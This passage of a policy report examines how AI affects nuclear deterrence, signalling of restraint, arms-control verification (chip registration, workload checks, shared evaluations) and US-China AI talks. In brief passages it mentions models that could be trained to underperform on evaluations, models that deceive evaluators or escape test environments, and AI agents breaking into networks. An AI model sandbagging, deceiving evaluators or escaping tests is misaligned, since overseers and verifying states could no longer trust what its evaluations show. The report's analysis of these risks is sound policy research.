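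A frightened state will probably start by building more warheads, launchers and submarines. More targets make the attacker's task harder, as the table shows, so this can strengthen deterrence. But a rival can't easily tell whether the new missiles are for retaliation or for a first strike, and may build more of its own. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, seems to have been partly a response to American missile defences, which were never able to stop a large Russian attack.

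A faster and cheaper response is to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. This makes missiles in silos less vulnerable because they may be launched before the attacker's warheads arrive, but a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it to his superiors as a malfunction.

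If leaders think they would have too little time to order a launch, they may authorize lower-ranking commanders in advance to fire. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and couldn't reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Such a system strengthens deterrence because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. But it also means more people, or a faulty machine, could start a nuclear war by mistake.

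These measures are most dangerous in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned attack by a confident state is unlikely, and worries more about two states that each fear the other is about to strike. A state might also attack the rival's AI projects, which Pimpale lists among the defender's options.

### Which states would trust machines?

Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state confident in its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to rely on unreliable AI to respond a few minutes faster. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept that risk. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be tempted to do so, and that Russia's weaker conventional forces help explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. The United States said in 2022 that it would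 keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Horowitz admits that hardly any evidence exists yet about how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems. His argument is plausible, but other motives could outweigh it. A dictator who distrusts his officers might prefer a machine even if his arsenal is secure. Armed forces also like to control their own weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch.

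A government could leave that decision to humans and still depend on AI to warn of an attack. Developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks because there are too few real ones. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a fairly reliable automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one, because they missed events the aid didn't flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. An officer in Petrov's position might trust an AI system more than Petrov trusted his computer. But a good system could recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when armed forces are likely to overestimate what the technology can do.

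Handing decisions to machines could also weaken deterrence by making restraint seem pointless. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that a threat works only if the rival believes that complying will keep it safe. A rival that thinks an AI system might attack anyway, and that nobody could call the system back, has less reason to hold its fire.

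Horowitz's argument also implies that a strong state can make itself less safe by getting better at finding a weak state's weapons. If the United States used AI to track North Korea's mobile launchers, it might destroy more of them in a war. But North Korea's leaders could respond by giving local commanders authority to fire or by relying on an automatic launch system. They might do so even if the tracking worked much less well than they feared.

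## Can states reveal or verify their AI strength without losing it?

A state can deter a rival with its AI only if the rival knows what the AI can do. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but the threat deters nobody because the machine is secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) uses the film to explain a problem for real armed forces, which can lose some capabilities by revealing them. The fictional machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but a rival that learned of a secret way into its computer network could close it.

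The US Navy had this problem in the 1960s, when it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. Washington kept the ability secret because it feared that Moscow would make its submarines quieter. If Washington had announced the ability without proof, Moscow might have thought it was bluffing. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

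### When is a secret worth giving up?

States don't always hide such abilities. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the rival could counter it. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted radio messages from Soviet air defence. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures. Around the same time, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a secret programme for disrupting Soviet command systems. It kept this programme secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

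A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a state has found a flaw in the software that runs its rival's command network. It would lose 60 in a war if it could use the flaw and 100 if it couldn't, and the chance of war is 10 per cent. If the state keeps the flaw secret, its expected loss is 6. If it reveals the flaw and the rival can't repair it, the rival becomes more cautious, the chance of war falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss is 3. But if the rival does repair it, the state can no longer use the flaw to fight or deter, and its expected loss is 10. Revealing the flaw lowers the expected loss only if the rival has less than a 43 per cent chance of repairing it.

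Now suppose the state has found a second, equally useful flaw. If the rival repairs the one it has heard about, the state's expected loss is 6, the same as if it had said nothing. The state can therefore reveal one flaw at no risk, as long as the repair doesn't also remove the other.

AI gives states reasons both to reveal the flaws they find and to keep them secret. A state whose model finds flaws easily loses less by revealing one, because it can more easily find a replacement. But a rival with a similar model can find and repair flaws faster, which is a reason for secrecy. A state with a clear lead gets more of the benefit than the harm, so it can safely reveal more than a state that is behind.

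A state can also reveal an ability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally. For example, a navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding the technical details of its missile.

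States can probably reveal their AI strength without losing it more easily than they can with most weapons. When the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network, it disclosed the ability without listing the flaws the models had used. OpenAI's mathematical proofs likewise show what its models can do without explaining how to train one. Such news may still help rivals by showing them that an ability is possible and worth looking for. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this kind of risk, that disclosure helps a technology spread.

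Secrecy also causes problems inside a government. Few American officials have access to all of the country's secret programmes, and Green and Long report that even in classified war games many players have to take secret weapons on trust. One American war-gamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may fail in battle if nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. A government could therefore overestimate its own secret AI weapon as badly as its rival underestimates it.

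Some states wait for a crisis before they reveal anything. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives three reasons for waiting: to avoid using force, to make a confrontation less risky, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The rival then has very little time to judge an ability it has never seen, and can't easily tell whether the state is acting from strength or weakness.

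### What makes a claim about AI believable?

A weak state can boast as easily as a strong one, so a claim of AI strength is convincing only if a weak state couldn't make it or would lose a lot by making it.

Public demonstrations meet this test if outsiders can check the result. A laboratory without a capable model can't publish hundreds of new proofs that a computer has verified. But a laboratory chooses what to publish, so outsiders see its successes and may not know how many attempts failed or how much people helped. Appearances can mislead even specialists. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ships with far better technology, because the Soviet ships carried their missiles and antennae on deck while the American ships carried theirs inside the hull.

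Publishing a model's weights is stronger evidence, since anyone can test the model for as long as they like. It also gives rivals a model they can use, and the developer can't take it back. But the developer gains users and influence. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are built on Chinese ones, according to *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from the consultancy Trivium China. Chinese companies therefore have good commercial reasons to publish, and a foreign government can't infer from their openness that they have no better models in private.

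Outside testing lets a developer keep its weights secret, but the results are only as believable as the tester. Beijing has little reason to trust an American evaluator who works inside an American company and lets the company remove sensitive passages from the report. It would be more likely to trust a tester it had chosen itself, but letting that person in would be much riskier for the company.

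All three methods can show that a state is strong. Reassuring a rival is harder, because the state has to show that it has no stronger system in reserve, or that it wouldn't use one.

### A promise that even an aggressive state would keep

Patell and Guest model the second of these options as a game between a leading state, A, and its rival, B. A is either restrained or aggressive. An aggressive A would gain by using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten B's survival, and a restrained A would not. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. The game has three moves:

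1. A sends a message of restraint, which it can back with some kind of cost.
2. B sees the message and either attacks or waits.
3. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

Suppose each state would lose 20 in a war, B would lose 100 if A used its advantage, and an aggressive A would gain 50 by using it. If the message doesn't affect what A will do later, B should attack whenever it thinks A is more than 20 per cent likely to be aggressive.

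A could accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive A would still gain 20 by breaking its word, so B learns nothing useful from the promise. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive A would lose 10 by breaking its word, so it would keep the promise. Both kinds of state make the same promise, so B still doesn't know whether A is aggressive, but it can safely wait either way.

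Spending money in advance doesn't work. If A pays 60 for a gesture of goodwill, the money is gone whatever A does later, so an aggressive A still gains 50 by using its advantage. An aggressive A would also spend up to 70 to avoid a war, compared with 20 for a restrained A, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate B. But if A hands over a deposit of 60 and gets it back only by keeping its promise, the effect is the same as with a penalty of 60.

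The penalty also has to be large enough to deter whoever governs A later. A government that valued dominance at 100 would break the promise and accept a penalty of 60. With these numbers, B should attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that such a government will be in power when A gains its advantage.

### Measures that could carry the message

Patell and Guest suggest several steps the United States could take soon to show restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could narrow the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations and secret weapons programmes from most of its members. Regular diplomacy is weak evidence of restraint,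 because a government can make private promises it doesn't intend to keep, but it could help Washington find out whether Beijing believes American assurances.

Each of these measures slightly increases the penalty for breaking a promise or makes a broken promise slightly less likely. Patell and Guest think that none would be enough alone, but that several together might be. The measures would help most if Beijing were only slightly more worried than it should be. In the example, modest measures could lower B's estimate of the probability that A is aggressive from 25 to 20 per cent, but they would hardly matter if the estimate were 80 per cent. Some could also backfire. If Washington announced new rules for secret weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons.

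Patell and Guest also describe more drastic measures, which they think the United States would be very unlikely to accept today. It could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. The chips would serve as the deposit did in the game. But AI might make the United States so rich that the chips no longer mattered to it, or so powerful that it could take them back by force.

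The United States could also build weapons that can't be used for a first strike, such as missiles that disable themselves if they enter a rival's airspace. The rival would then rely on inspections instead of a promise, and would have to confirm that nobody could remove the restriction and that the United States had no other weapons capable of the same attack.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

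States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides a lot of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see how to win a war against the state they inspect. That risk keeps states from letting inspectors go wherever they like, which would end the fear of cheating that people usually blame for the lack of agreements.

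In their model, state A inspects and state B promises not to arm. The inspections have to reveal enough to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Suppose the agreement limits what B's AI laboratories may develop. A needs at least a 70 per cent chance of catching B if B cheats, and A will exploit what it learns if the information is worth more than 20 to A. The figures are invented.

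| What A can see | A's chance of catching B | Value to A of the other secrets it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 20% | 0 |
| The number of chips in each building | 50% | 5 |
| The work the chips are doing | 80% | 30 |
| All code and model weights | 95% | 80 |

No row meets both conditions, so the states can't agree, although each would prefer a deal to an arms race. If engineers found a way for A to check the chips' work without reading the code, the 30 might fall to 10, and a deal would be possible. The states could also choose a rule that is easier to check, such as a limit on the number of chips.

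Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, yet the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor alone. Inspections became possible only when both thought inspectors would learn little else.

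Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access will reveal whether a state is arming. That is reasonable for an agreement about missile factories, but not for one about what an AI model can do, because even the staff of the lab that built the model may not know.

### The dead zone and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look very closely to tell them apart. AI is also used so widely across a country's armed forces and economy that such an inspection would expose far more than the forbidden system.

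Nuclear technology has only half of this problem. Inspectors need close access because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but that access reveals little about the country's aircraft, banks or communications. Anti-satellite weapons are more like AI. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a proposed ban to cover the American Space Shuttle because it might be able to interfere with satellites. The United States said the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify that, and the talks failed.

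Vaynman and Volpe would therefore make military AI easier to recognise rather than try to limit AI itself. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products and outsiders could lose access to valuable markets.

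The proposal would probably help states that want others to recognise their military systems, for instance to avoid an accidental clash. It would do less against a state planning a surprise, because that state could leave the watermark off. An army might also use an ordinary commercial model, leaving no military version to mark. Distinct hardware would be harder to evade because few factories can make advanced chips, but armies would have to stop using the chips they already have.

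Political upheaval may sometimes make rivals more willing to accept such arrangements. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that used to rely on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, but intensive verification is the kind that AI makes most difficult.

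### What agreed checks can establish

Researchers have proposed many ways for states to check each other's AI programmes by consent. Most provide information about compute, and only a few reveal anything about capability.

| Check | Compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | How many declared chips there are and roughly where | Almost nothing |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and running | Little, unless staff or records reveal more |
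| Workload checks | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | A rough limit on how large a training run could have been |
| Shared evaluations | Almost nothing | The least that the tested model can do |

**Chip registration** and on-site inspection are the most popular of these ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements and found each idea in seven of them. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes chips that report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This reveals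 less to a rival than a visit would, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

A register lists only chips that states declare or that inspectors track from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control declared chips even if every other check failed, because they could cut the power to the building. They consider undeclared chips the weakest point of any agreement, since outsiders can't reliably find smaller sites. But if inspectors tracked all new chips from the factory, a state could hide only chips it already had when it signed, and those would gradually become obsolete.

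**On-site inspection** lets inspectors talk to people as well as count machines. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well for verifying many kinds of claim, including claims about models. An engineer may know that a stronger model exists even if no instrument on site would reveal it, which is also why a government might refuse to let inspectors meet its engineers.

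**Workload checks** are meant to show what the chips have been used for. The owner keeps a log of every job, and inspectors run some of the jobs again in a data centre that both sides trust. If 5 per cent of the logged jobs are false, repeating 20 jobs chosen at random gives a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false job, and repeating 60 gives a 95 per cent chance. But the two sides first have to build a data centre that neither can spy on, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very difficult.

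Even a very good check can leave too much computing time unexplained. Suppose a site has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors verify 98 per cent of their working time over a year. The other 2 per cent equals 20,000 chips running all year, which could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, more than twice what Anthropic needed for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Inspectors could reduce this risk by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128-chip groups with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but the groups couldn't exchange the huge amounts of data needed to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so this check would reveal relatively little.

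A limit on training compute would also become less useful every year. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, a state limited to 10^26 operations could by then train a model that needs 6 × 10^26 today. The states would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing exactly how fast each other's algorithms were improving.

**Shared evaluations** test capability directly. Both sides agree on the test program, and the model runs inside a protected part of a chip, where neither side can see the other's secrets. The same hardware can help confirm that the developer has submitted the model it actually uses. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a determined state, and noted that the science of testing was at an early stage. The developer could also have trained the model to do badly on the tests, or withheld a better one.

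Testers also reveal their own concerns. If Washington asked to test whether a Chinese model could find a particular kind of submarine, Beijing would learn what worried the US Navy. Washington could leave out such questions to protect itself, but the evaluation would then miss the abilities US officials most wanted to know about.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the technical methods needed years of development. They argued that states could often make up for this by giving inspectors more access, making a workable agreement possible even at short notice. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests that granting this access would be hardest for the states that most need an agreement.

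### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which are much less than inspections. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two governments agreed in September to keep talking about AI safety and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from an American policy organisation, reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, but neither side agreed to slow AI development.

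An incident channel doesn't require states to reveal how strong their AI is. Washington could use it to tell Beijing quickly that a break-in by an American AI agent was an accident, but Beijing would want to see the agent's records before believing this. News of an incident may arrive late, as it did in Australia after the OpenAI agent's breach. Trivium China's discussion of China's response to COVID-19 also suggests that Beijing would become more secretive after a serious incident.

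Chinese officials have other reasons to be wary of safety talks. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Beijing also has grounds to suspect that Washington wants to probe China's abilities. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials told Chow (2026) that safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were making the case for talks to an American audience, but a Chinese official could take the same argument as a reason to disclose very little.

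Beijing may also see less need for an agreement. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many people in China find Western warnings about runaway AI remote, and Beijing could respond to a rogue system by cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. A government that trusts its own controls has little reason to reveal military secrets to get an agreement. But Beijing's view may be changing. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* describes new Chinese guidance that lists self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments as risks.

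The Korea Times recommends a modest aim for the talks, which is for each side to learn what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about those fears, separately from their trade disputes. This is probably the most achievable option because it would reveal little about military strength. China's developers could also publish more without a treaty. In the past year, only five of the ten leading Chinese developers released safety test results with any of their models.

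### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than either government by agreeing to let independent evaluators such as METR work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that such evaluators follow a model throughout its training, with checkpoints that take effect if the model shows certain dangerous abilities.

The Indian Express compares this with China, where regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms and require a security assessment before it offers a model to the public. No Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal about commercial models, but they have no independent report to show foreigners, who might doubt such a report anyway.

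Embedded evaluators could still be useful between rivals, because they are learning to describe what a model can do without revealing how it works. The heavy redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how hard this is. Even two American companies have found mutual testing difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI only came close to agreeing earlier that year to stress-test each other's models, even for models already available to the public.
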